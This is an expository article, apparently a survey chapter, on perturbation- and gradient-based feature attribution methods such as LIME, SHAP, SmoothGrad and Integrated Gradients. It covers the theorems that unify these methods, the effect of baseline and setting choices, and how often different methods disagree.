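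| Method | Perturbed input | Distribution of ξ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Normal with standard deviation σ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Normal with standard deviation σ | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x + ξ | Normal, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx | A single number, uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | ξx | A single number, uniform from a to 1, with a approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
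| LIME | x ⊙ ξ | Masks, with those near the original more likely | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x ⊙ ξ | Masks, in proportion to the Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x ⊙ ξ | Masks with a single 1 | Squared error |

C-LIME (Continuous LIME) is a simplified version of LIME for numerical features. The last five rows use multiplication, so they treat zero as the baseline. To use another baseline, an analyst can subtract it from each feature.

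### Theorem 1: methods that average gradients

Theorem 1 covers the four gradient methods. With Gaussian noise added to the input, gradient matching gives SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. With the input scaled by a uniformly distributed random multiplier, it gives Integrated Gradients, which becomes gradient times input as the range of the multiplier narrows towards 1.

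A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so gradient matching finds the w with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients of f at the perturbed inputs. The mean of those gradients minimizes this distance. With additive noise ξ, that mean is E[∇f(x + ξ)], which is SmoothGrad.

Raising ξᵢ by a small amount raises feature i by xᵢ times as much, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to ξᵢ is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Its mean is xᵢ times the average gradient on the line from zero to x, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the derivative with respect to ξ is 2 when ξ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 1, the same attribution as before.

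This works only if all the features share one multiplier. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0. If each feature had an independent multiplier, the same calculation would give 5/6 and 1/2, which add up to 4/3, although the output is 1.

With a shared multiplier, approximating the function's outputs in the neighbourhood is not enough to determine the attribution. The perturbed inputs now all lie on one line, and along that line min(x₁, x₂) equals the multiplier. A linear model of the multipliers with weights 1 and 0 reproduces these outputs perfectly, but so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as one half each. Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0 because the gradient also reflects how f behaves just off the line.

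### From regression to gradients

C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise but different losses. C-LIME's squared error needs only the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad's gradient matching needs the model's derivatives. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that the two methods still agree in expectation, meaning with unlimited samples.

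C-LIME draws ξ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and chooses an intercept a and a slope w to minimise

E[ (f(x + ξ) − a − wξ)² ].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that

E[ξ f(x + ξ)] − a E[ξ] − w E[ξ²] = 0.

The noise has E[ξ] = 0 and E[ξ²] = σ², so the intercept drops out and

w = E[ξ f(x + ξ)] / σ².

This is the covariance between the noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. The next step is a result called Stein's lemma. The normal density p satisfies p′(ξ) = −ξ p(ξ)/σ², so one can replace ξ p(ξ) with −σ² p′(ξ) and integrate by parts:

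E[ξ f(x + ξ)] = ∫ f(x + ξ) ξ p(ξ) dξ = −σ² ∫ f(x + ξ) p′(ξ) dξ = σ² ∫ f′(x + ξ) p(ξ) dξ.

The boundary terms vanish because the normal density falls to zero faster than any ordinary f can grow. Dividing by σ² gives

w = E[ f′(x + ξ) ],

which is SmoothGrad. With several features and independent noise, the cross terms E[ξᵢξⱼ] are zero, and the same calculation applies to each feature separately. Agarwal and colleagues also prove the result for correlated noise.

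For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with σ = 1, SmoothGrad gave about 0.16. C-LIME gives the same number without computing a derivative, by fitting a regression line to the function's outputs at noisy inputs. Most of these inputs fall on the flat part of the function, but those below 1 have lower outputs, which give the line a slope of about 0.16.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if f has jumps. If a decision tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the input being explained, the derivative is 0 on both sides, so SmoothGrad gives 0 with any number of samples, while C-LIME with σ = 1 gives a slope of about 0.4. The two methods therefore agree for neural networks with continuous outputs but can disagree for trees.

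SmoothGrad and C-LIME can also disagree when samples are few. SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from each backward pass, while C-LIME gets one number from each query and has to separate the effects of all d features by regression. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of samples needed grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

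This equivalence is useful because a property proved for one method also holds for the other. Agarwal and colleagues show that if no gradient of f is longer than M, moving the input by a distance r changes the SmoothGrad explanation by at most rM/(2σ). With unlimited samples, the same bound holds for C-LIME.

However, C-LIME differs from the LIME that most people use. It samples from a normal distribution centred on the input, gives every sample equal weight and has no penalty for complexity. It also doesn't sort numerical features into bins, as LIME's default software does. The proof connects SmoothGrad to ordinary linear regression on noisy inputs, but does not show that SmoothGrad agrees with LIME on masked images or text.

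### Theorem 2: methods that use masks

Squared error with random masks gives LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion, depending on the distribution of the masks (Theorem 2). For LIME and KernelSHAP, the proof turns the regression weights into probabilities. Giving some uniformly drawn masks more weight has the same expected loss, up to a constant factor, as drawing those masks more often.

Suppose LIME explains min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) with a weight that halves for each feature a mask removes. The weights are 1 for the mask that keeps both features, 1/2 for each mask that removes one, and 1/4 for the mask that removes both. Normalized to sum to 1, they become the probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. An unweighted regression on masks drawn with these probabilities gives each feature 1/3, the same as the weighted regression.

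That result assumes a regression with an intercept, but the linear model in Han and colleagues' statement of the theorem has none. Without an intercept, the same masks and probabilities give each feature 0.6. The intercept makes no difference for C-LIME, because its noise averages zero, but it matters for masks of zeros and ones, which don't average zero. KernelSHAP needs a different adjustment, because it gives the full and empty masks infinite weight, which no probability can represent.

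Occlusion fits less well. A mask with a single 1 keeps one feature and removes all the others, whereas Occlusion does the opposite. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), keeping either feature alone gives an output of 1, so a regression on these outputs would give each feature 1, whereas Occlusion gives each 0. In the full proof, Han and colleagues therefore replace the output with f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − ξ)), the drop in output when the marked feature is removed. The regression then has one coefficient for each of the d differences, so it fits perfectly for any model, and its coefficients are just the differences Occlusion has already computed.

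### The experimental check

Han and colleagues also compared the framework's output with that of Captum, a standard public software library. They used World Health Organization data on life expectancy, with 2,938 observations of countries between 2000 and 2015 and 20 numerical features. They trained a linear regression and three neural networks, chose 100 test points at random, and explained each prediction with seven of the methods. They computed every explanation twice, once with Captum and once by fitting the corresponding linear model from the table. The methods that use sampling had 1,000 perturbations each.

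For the network with three hidden layers, the two versions of each method were very close. SmoothGrad approached the plain gradient as the noise shrank, and Integrated Gradients approached gradient times input as its range narrowed. Han and colleagues report similar results for the other models and for a second dataset, of home-equity credit applications.

This confirms that the algebra and the code match, but it is weaker evidence about how the methods relate to one another. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed one cluster, and the other five methods formed a second. Nearly linear networks would produce these same clusters, because for a linear model the first two methods return the weights and the other five return the weights times the inputs. The three networks may well have been nearly linear. Their mean squared errors on the test data were between 0.000081 and 0.000082, compared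 with 0.000098 for the linear regression, so curvature could have improved the predictions only slightly.

### How much the equivalences explain

Several of the equivalences are true "mostly by definition", as Han and colleagues acknowledge for LIME and KernelSHAP. Those two methods are linear regressions on masks, and C-LIME is a linear regression on noisy inputs, so describing all three as linear approximations adds little. The results for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are more informative, since neither method was designed as a regression.

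The proof of Theorem 1 uses very little about gradients. The mean of any collection of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so one can present almost any method that averages something as the solution to a fitting problem. The condition on the loss keeps the framework from including everything. For example, it excludes saliency maps that use absolute values. If f(x) = −x, the absolute gradient is 1, and the corresponding linear model is g(x) = x. A loss that compares absolute gradients is then zero, even though g = −f.

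A bigger difficulty is that five of the eight methods do not approximate f as a function of the input. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same inputs, and write that LIME's use of binary inputs to approximate a model with continuous inputs "is not true function approximation". Yet in their proofs for LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, g takes the mask or multiplier ξ as input. Gradient times input inherits this problem.

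For the lender's formula, this is the difference between weights of 2 and −4 on income and debt themselves, and weights of 100 and −40 on a multiplier of each. Han and colleagues point out that if g took the perturbed input instead, Integrated Gradients would lose its multiplication by the input and gradient times input would become the plain gradient. They separately argue for methods that recover the model's own weights.

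The eight methods share a form but apply it to two different functions. Only three approximate the model as a function of its original inputs, and the other five approximate a function of the mask. Someone who wants to know how a text classifier responds to the presence of a word may care more about the function of the mask than about derivatives with respect to the word's embedding.

### Other attempts at unification

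Other researchers have found common forms that cover different sets of methods. Ancona and colleagues write several methods as the distance from a baseline multiplied by a modified gradient. DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules, and one version, ε-LRP, replaces the derivative with the unit's output divided by its input.

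For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the derivative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. The equivalence does not hold for other units, such as a sigmoid, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. When a sigmoid's input is 0.01, its output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while its derivative never exceeds 0.25.

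Ancona and colleagues also identify when the methods they compare must agree. Their test is whether the attributions of a group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. All the methods pass this test for groups of every size if and only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is not enough to describe how features act in combination.

Interactions are the starting point for Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They expand f as a Taylor series around a baseline and sort its terms into independent effects, which involve one feature, and interaction effects, which involve several. Each method then amounts to a rule for sharing out these effects. Their example is a classifier that scores a picture as a study room:

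f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 and one third of the interaction effect of 2, and gives the desk and the lamp two thirds each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every object involved, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each. These add up to 9, because Occlusion has counted the interaction three times.

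Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each independent effect to its own feature, divide each interaction only among the features involved, and ensure that the shares add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy all three principles. They can still produce different attributions, because the principles allow an interaction to be divided in more than one way. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value assigns one half to each feature, while Integrated Gradients assigns two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂.

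Deng and colleagues suggest that a system covering more methods is more likely to reflect the essential factors behind attributions. This is not a strong argument by itself, because a weighted sum of effects is a flexible form, and the information is in the weights each method uses. The Taylor series also requires a smooth function. For example, the series for min(x, 1) around zero is x, which gives 2 at x = 2, where the function is 1. Deng and colleagues note this problem for ReLU networks and use a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

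Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, avoid derivatives by using functional ANOVA, the decomposition behind Sobol indices. They distinguish three ways to handle the features left out when computing each piece of the decomposition: set them to a baseline, average over their overall distribution, or average over their distribution given the features still present. They prove that with a baseline, and when f equals its Taylor series, the pieces equal Deng and colleagues' effects.

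The choice matters even for the lender's linear formula. The average applicant has an income of 60 and debts of 10. Relative to that average, an income of 50 contributes −20 by either of the first two routes. If debts rise by an average of 0.1 for each extra unit of income, an applicant whose income is 10 below average would be expected to have debts 1 below average, which adds 4 points. The third route counts those 4 points as part of the effect of income, so it gives −16.

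Once the individual effects and interactions have been defined, game theory provides ways to combine them. In the study-room example, the book can be credited with its own effect alone (3), with that effect plus an equal share of its interactions (3⅔), or with that effect plus all of its interactions (5). The same framework can summarise how predictions vary over a whole dataset. When the features are independent, this summary gives Sobol indices, so the framework links local attribution to global sensitivity analysis more directly than a linear fit does.

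Zhang and colleagues extend the claim beyond input features, pointing out that researchers use the same techniques of perturbation, gradients and linear approximation to attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples and internal components. For instance, one can measure the influence of a training example by removing it and retraining the model, which resembles Occlusion. Datamodels fits a linear model to the results of many such retrainings, much as LIME fits one to the model's outputs on masked inputs. The parallels are in technique, since removing a word from an input sentence answers a different question from removing a sentence from the training data.

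### Methods that do not fit

Han and colleagues list several well-known methods that fall outside their framework. One group, which includes guided backpropagation, gives attributions that depend too little on the model. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through a network. They cite theoretical work showing that its maps are largely independent of the model, and an explanation that hardly changes with the model cannot approximate it. They also place Grad-CAM in this group, a method that weights each internal feature map of an image network by its average gradient.

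Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because their attributions also depend on how a network is built, while an approximation to f should depend only on f. But DeepLIFT satisfies all of Deng and colleagues' principles, and Ancona and colleagues find that it usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, except in networks that multiply features together. Its exclusion follows from a strict definition of approximation and does not show that its results are unrelated to those of the other methods.

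LRP is harder to regard as sensitivity analysis, because its definition involves no change to the input. Suppose a unit has an output of 2, made up of a contribution of 3 from one input and −1 from another. The basic rule divides the output in proportion to these contributions, so it returns 3 and −1. A popular variant divides the output among the positive contributions only, so it returns 2 and 0.

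The variant can lose information that a perturbation would reveal. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. For a correct answer of "squares", the variant gave positive scores to the circles as well as the squares, although the circles counted against the answer. But ε-LRP can be interpreted in terms of small changes to the input, at least for ReLU networks, because there it equals gradient times input. Whether LRP is a form of sensitivity analysis therefore depends on the rule.

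### Sensitivity and contribution

Mamalakis and colleagues also draw a more basic distinction. Sensitivity concerns what would change the output, and contribution concerns what produced it. (They reserve the word "attribution" for contribution.) Their example is

f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0).

When x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) outputs 0 + 1 = 1. Its derivative is cos(0) = 1 for x₁ and −sin(0) = 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But the x₁ term is 0 and the x₂ term is 1, so the whole output seems to come from x₂. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the features in opposite orders. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. Mamalakis and colleagues consider both equally valuable.

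The difference can matter for a decision. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. For somebody with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the model predicts 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. But the next dollar should go into the second, where it will add nearly ten times as much. The gradient measures this effect of an extra dollar, so it is the right tool for choosing where to invest but a poor way to explain where the 115,000 dollars came from.

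So a single notion of importance cannot serve both purposes, but contribution may still depend on the choice of perturbation. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution is ill-defined without a reference point, even for very simple models, because the prediction has to be compared with something.

The sine-and-cosine example illustrates this better than it first appears to. Giving x₂ the credit for cos(0) = 1 looks like reading the answer off the formula, but one can write the same function as

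f(x₁, x₂) = (sin(x₁) + 1) + (cos(x₂) − 1).

At (0, 0), the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so x₁ now seems to have produced the whole output, although the function has not changed. Deciding between the two readings requires a reference to compare x₁ and x₂ with. The contributions are 0 and 1 with a baseline of (0, π/2), but 1 and 0 with a baseline of (−π/2, 0). The output is zero at both baselines, so the common advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero does not determine which to use. With a baseline of (0, 0), both contributions are 0, because the input and the baseline are the same. Averaging each variable over a full cycle gives 0 and 1 again. This is a reasonable defence of the original answer, but averaging is also a choice of reference.

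A method can have a baseline that its user never chose. Mamalakis and colleagues show this with their images of frames, in which frame pixels had a value of 1 and all others 0. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Gradient times input and most versions of LRP then gave very different maps. The bodies of the frames, whose pixels were now 0, received no attribution, and only their outlines stood out. The same happened to Integrated Gradients, because it still used an image of zeros as its baseline. The plain gradient gave similar results before and after the shift.

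The lender could produce the same effect by recording each income as its difference from the average and adjusting the formula to keep every score the same. Gradient times input would then use the average as its baseline instead of zero, and the attribution for an income of 50 would change from +100 to −20.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, build this distinction into their classification. They separate sensitivity methods from attribution methods, and divide the latter into those with an implicit baseline, such as gradient times input and LRP, and those whose baseline the user chooses, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They trained a neural network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three known equations, which let them compute a separate reference answer for each of the three families. They conclude that the families answer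 different questions and are not competing estimates of one true explanation. The evidence comes from a system with only three variables, but the algebra of the simpler examples supports the same conclusion.

Once the analyst states a reference point, a contribution describes how the output would differ if some features had their reference values. This is still sensitivity analysis in the broad sense, which includes large changes as well as tiny ones. Methods that share this foundation can still give different answers, because it doesn't specify which features to change or what to change them to.

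## How much does the explanation depend on the chosen perturbation?

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ has an output of 2 at the input (1, 2). Its gradient there is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Replacing each feature in turn with 0 reduces the output to 0 both times, so the attributions are (2, 2) and the features tie. Replacing each in turn with 1 gives attributions of (0, 1), because x₁ is already 1, and ranks x₂ first.

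The model is the same in all three cases. When one feature stays fixed, f is linear in the other, with a slope of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the effect of replacing a feature is its slope times the distance it moves. The analyst sets that distance by choosing the replacement value. A value of 0 moves x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2, which cancels the difference in slopes. A value of 1 leaves x₁ unchanged and moves x₂ by 1, so only x₂ has an effect. With a value of −1, the attributions become (4, 3) and x₁ ranks first again.

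### Noise, scheme and question

Many methods draw their replacement values at random. Suppose the analyst replaces each feature with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 and averages the results. The attributions approach (0, 1), the same as for replacement with 1, because 1 is the average draw. The standard error of the attribution of x₁ is about 0.37 with 10 draws and about 0.01 with 10,000, so more samples nearly eliminate this kind of variation.

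If the analyst draws between 0 and 4 instead, the attributions approach (−2, 0). More draws will not bring them back to (0, 1), because changing the range changes the perturbation scheme, and the new scheme has a different answer.

The gradient and the zero replacement also differ because the gradient measures sensitivity, while the zero replacement measures contribution. Whether two schemes are competing answers to the same question depends on what the user wants to know. If a lender wants to compare an applicant with typical applicants, two ways of constructing a "typical applicant" are competing answers. Setting income and debt to zero makes a different comparison, with an applicant who has neither.

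### Baselines for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit when the image classifier Inception V4 predicts "killer whale". With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. Sturmfels and colleagues also imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If a model rated this patient as high-risk, a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no credit for the prediction.

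Sturmfels and colleagues try four alternatives, each of which has a drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the original avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so is a poor stand-in for missing information.
- A blurred copy gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- An image of uniform random noise will match some of the original pixels by chance, and those pixels get little credit.
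- Gaussian noise around the original image has the same problem.

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches but leaves open which distribution to draw the baselines from, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether they have "simply postponed the problem". One option, called expected gradients, is to draw real images from the training data. In a test on 1,000 images, the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's score fell. Baselines drawn from uniform noise or the training data did better than most others, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The researchers reach no conclusion about which baseline is best.

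Their saliency maps cover only four photographs, which would be weak evidence for a claim about how often the baseline matters. The blind spot follows from the formula, so no larger sample is needed to establish it.

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug et al., 2021) compared common baselines on tabular data and concluded that the choice can have a "dramatic impact" on attribution quality. In a simulated-data example from *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), a baseline found by orthogonal projection gave only positive attributions for a sample, while a baseline far from that sample did not. A change of sign matters more to most users than a change of size, because it reverses whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

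Some baselines are chosen so that the attribution answers a different question. Sarpong and Commey mention baselines for which the network's prediction is itself meaningful, such as an example from another class. If the input is a picture of a dog and the baseline is a picture of a cat, the attribution explains why the network's output differs between the two pictures, rather than what the network detected in the picture of the dog.

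### Patch size, colour and segmentation

Occlusion requires the analyst to choose a patch size. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and slid patches of different sizes across it. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because no single patch hid enough of the ball to change the score substantially. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches produced a highlighted area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the analyst may not know in advance.

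The analyst also has to choose what replaces the removed parts of the input. For images, LIME usually replaces each removed patch with its average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability. When they covered every patch but one with its average colour, the probability was still 77 per cent, but when they used black instead, it fell to 9 per cent. The average colours preserve so much of the picture that the network can still recognise the dog.

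Sokol and Flach then repeated the comparison on 100 images with eight ways of colouring the patches. They split each image into between 5 and 40 patches, covered a growing number of them in random patterns, and measured how far the network's probability moved from its original value. Average colours hid consistently less than the alternatives, and the gap widened as the patches got smaller, since small patches tend to be nearly uniform in colour already. But black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours all behaved much alike. So the evidence against average colours is fairly strong, and the evidence that the choice among solid colours matters is weak, at least on average over many images. (The experiment measured predictions, not attributions, so two colours with the same average effect could still rank the patches of one image differently.)

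The largest comparison of these settings is by Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They broke perturbation methods into steps and recombined them into more than 300 procedures, which they ran on 1,000 images and three networks. One step computes attributions from the network's outputs, using the formulas from LIME, SHAP, RISE, Prediction Difference Analysis and others. Other steps divide the image into patches and select which patches to remove together.

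They scored each explanation by removing pixels twice, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important, and subtracting the network's average prediction in the second case from that in the first. With 4,000 to 8,000 random masks, the four formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent. When the same number of masks mostly kept nearly all or nearly none of the patches, the formulas scored between 14.7 and 18.8 per cent. Replacing a square grid with patches that follow the colours in the image raised the scores by 1 to 3 percentage points, while the formulas differed from each other by about 1 point.

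Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, which usually gets most of the attention, has little impact, but their results contain an exception. With only 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 while the other two scored 16.0. The images had about 49 patches, so a linear surrogate had to estimate roughly 50 coefficients from 50 observations. Simple averages are much less sensitive to noise in that situation. The score also uses its own removal scheme, so it can show that these settings change the explanation, but not which explanation is closest to the truth.

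### Settings compared with random seeds

Changing a method's perturbation settings can affect its results much more than rerunning it with another random seed, so the choice of settings is worth debating. Bansal and colleagues compared the two effects on 1,735 images and four networks, using a test that adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and records how quickly the network's score rises. Changing the number of patches in LIME made the average test result vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest area it can blur to bring the network's score near zero, changing the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect of changing the seed.

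These ratios exaggerate the difference for a single explanation, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all the images before comparing them. If a seed's effects on different images are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks their average by a factor of about 42. A setting that shifts the score in the same direction on every image keeps its full effect. On one image, the ratio of 130.5 could therefore be as low as about 3. The number of patches would still matter more than the seed, but a user looking at one LIME explanation has reason to worry about both.

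SmoothGrad has both kinds of variation. Bansal and colleagues found that its maps are sensitive to the number of noisy copies and the amount of noise. Averaging more copies brings the map closer to a fixed limit, so differences between maps made with 50 and 800 copies are sampling noise. The amount of noise, σ, determines the limit itself, as it did for min(x, 1).

The model also affects how much explanations vary. Two of the four networks had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. When Bansal and colleagues varied the settings, the scores of explanations for these networks varied less than half as much as those for ordinary networks. This fits the algebra, since methods that use different neighbourhoods give more similar slopes when the function is closer to a straight line. However, the training did not consistently stabilise explanations from occlusion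 and LIME, which cover whole patches instead of changing pixels slightly.

### LIME's kernel width and sampling range

LIME's kernel width, σ, controls how quickly the weights fall as masks remove more patches. In the formulation of LIME in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), a mask that removes k patches has the weight exp(−k/σ²).

The kernel width makes no difference for a linear model if LIME uses masks and no penalty, because the surrogate fits perfectly under any weights. It can make a large difference when features interact, as in min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), where equal weights gave each feature an attribution of one half. At LIME's default of σ = 0.25 for images, each feature removed divides a sample's weight by about 9 million. Both attributions then fall to about one ten-millionth, which is practically the same as the zero that occlusion gives. A narrow kernel therefore makes LIME behave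 much like removing one feature at a time, and its attributions no longer show that either feature alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

In 2020, Garreau and von Luxburg published a theoretical analysis of LIME's settings for tabular data. Sokol and Flach point out that the analysis relies on restrictive assumptions, such as a linear model, so it leaves open much of what happens when features interact.

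A narrow kernel also makes LIME noisy. With 20 patches there are about a million masks, and 21 of them keep at least 19 patches. A random sample of 1,000 masks has about a 2 per cent chance of including one of these. All the other masks have weights close to zero, so the penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, dominates the fit. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with 10 different seeds on each of 100 images and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches. With the default kernel width and more than 2,000 masks, two runs typically shared only about 11 of the 20.

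Tan and colleagues fix this by drawing masks in proportion to their weights instead of drawing them evenly and weighting them afterwards. The new version converges to the same explanation as LIME but is stable with 200 to 400 masks. This is good evidence that much of LIME's instability is sampling noise, which better sampling can remove without changing the perturbation scheme. A wider kernel also makes LIME more stable, but it changes the explanation that LIME converges to.

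Another version of GLIME adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of masking patches. Tan and colleagues count it as an advantage that this version needs no reference image to represent missing patches. But a linear regression on Gaussian noise estimates the same thing as SmoothGrad, so this version avoids the choice of reference by measuring the response to small changes in the image rather than the effect of removing a patch. The analyst still has to choose the noise, and Tan and colleagues found that Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise gave their best fits at different distances from the original image.

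For tabular data, LIME samples numerical features from a normal distribution around the input, and the width of that distribution can determine which features LIME identifies as important. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three to divide the inputs into six regions, and within each region a different set of three features determined the label. The researchers trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times at one point in each region.

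With the default width, LIME mostly picked the three features that separate the regions. For one of the regions, Zhang and colleagues also made the width ten times smaller, and LIME then picked the three features that mattered inside it. They describe the default result as a failure to reflect what is locally important, but it could equally be a correct answer to a different question. The forest depends on the first three features to tell the regions apart and on the other three within this region, and each width reveals one of these facts. The local features come from the rule that generated the labels. The forest might not have learned that rule, but the result with the smaller width suggests that it did in this region.

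Zhang and colleagues also found cases with hardly any noise. On data about criminal defendants, LIME picked the same features run after run. LIME's instability in one application is therefore weak evidence of how unstable it will be in another.

### The disagreement problem

People who use these methods seldom vary the patch size or kernel width in a controlled way. More often they run two methods with their usual settings and find that the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements.

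The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not mind that the values differed, since 24 of them considered values from different methods not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position in both.

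They then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, lists seven features and a label for risk of reoffending for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words.

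Some of these measures need a comparison with chance. Two random rankings of the seven features in COMPAS would share, on average, 71 per cent of their top five, so high feature agreement on that dataset would mean little. The news texts averaged about 44 words, and two random rankings of that many words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so values just under 0.1 are low but better than chance.

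Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until further samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. Much more of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which return slopes, agreed closely with each other. So did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which multiply slopes by feature values or distances from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In the lender's linear formula, this multiplication was enough to reverse the order of income and debt.

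On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Attribution methods can disagree even when none of their explanations is false. Both attributions for the lender's formula are correct, yet they rank its two features in opposite orders. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each method is more likely to produce a false explanation in its own way. That is possible, but disagreement alone does not show it. In practice, a user who receives two conflicting rankings without the question each one answers cannot tell whether either is wrong.

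*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more, with developers controlling the amount of agreement alongside accuracy. This could help where the model's curvature causes the disagreement. It helps less where the methods measure different quantities, because slopes and contributions can rank features differently even in a linear model.

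### What "arbitrary" can mean

Critics often call the choice of perturbation arbitrary. They may mean that the analyst did not state it, that nobody had a good reason for it, or that the model and the data leave several choices open.

Sokol and Flach complain that many explanation tools use default patches and colours whose assumptions go unexamined. A user who keeps LIME's defaults may not know that there was a choice. Pihlgren and Främling make a related complaint that research papers often compare complete methods and credit the formula for differences that may come from the patches or the sampling. Reporting the settings would solve this problem, but it would not ensure that the settings are good.

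The best evidence that people often choose between explanations without a principled reason is a user study by Krishna and colleagues. They showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations of the network trained on COMPAS and asked which they would rely on. (The paper reports 24 participants in one place and 25 in another.) In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Participants who disagreed about a pair had no principled way to settle it. The study was small, and it measured what people do, so it does not show that good reasons are impossible to find.

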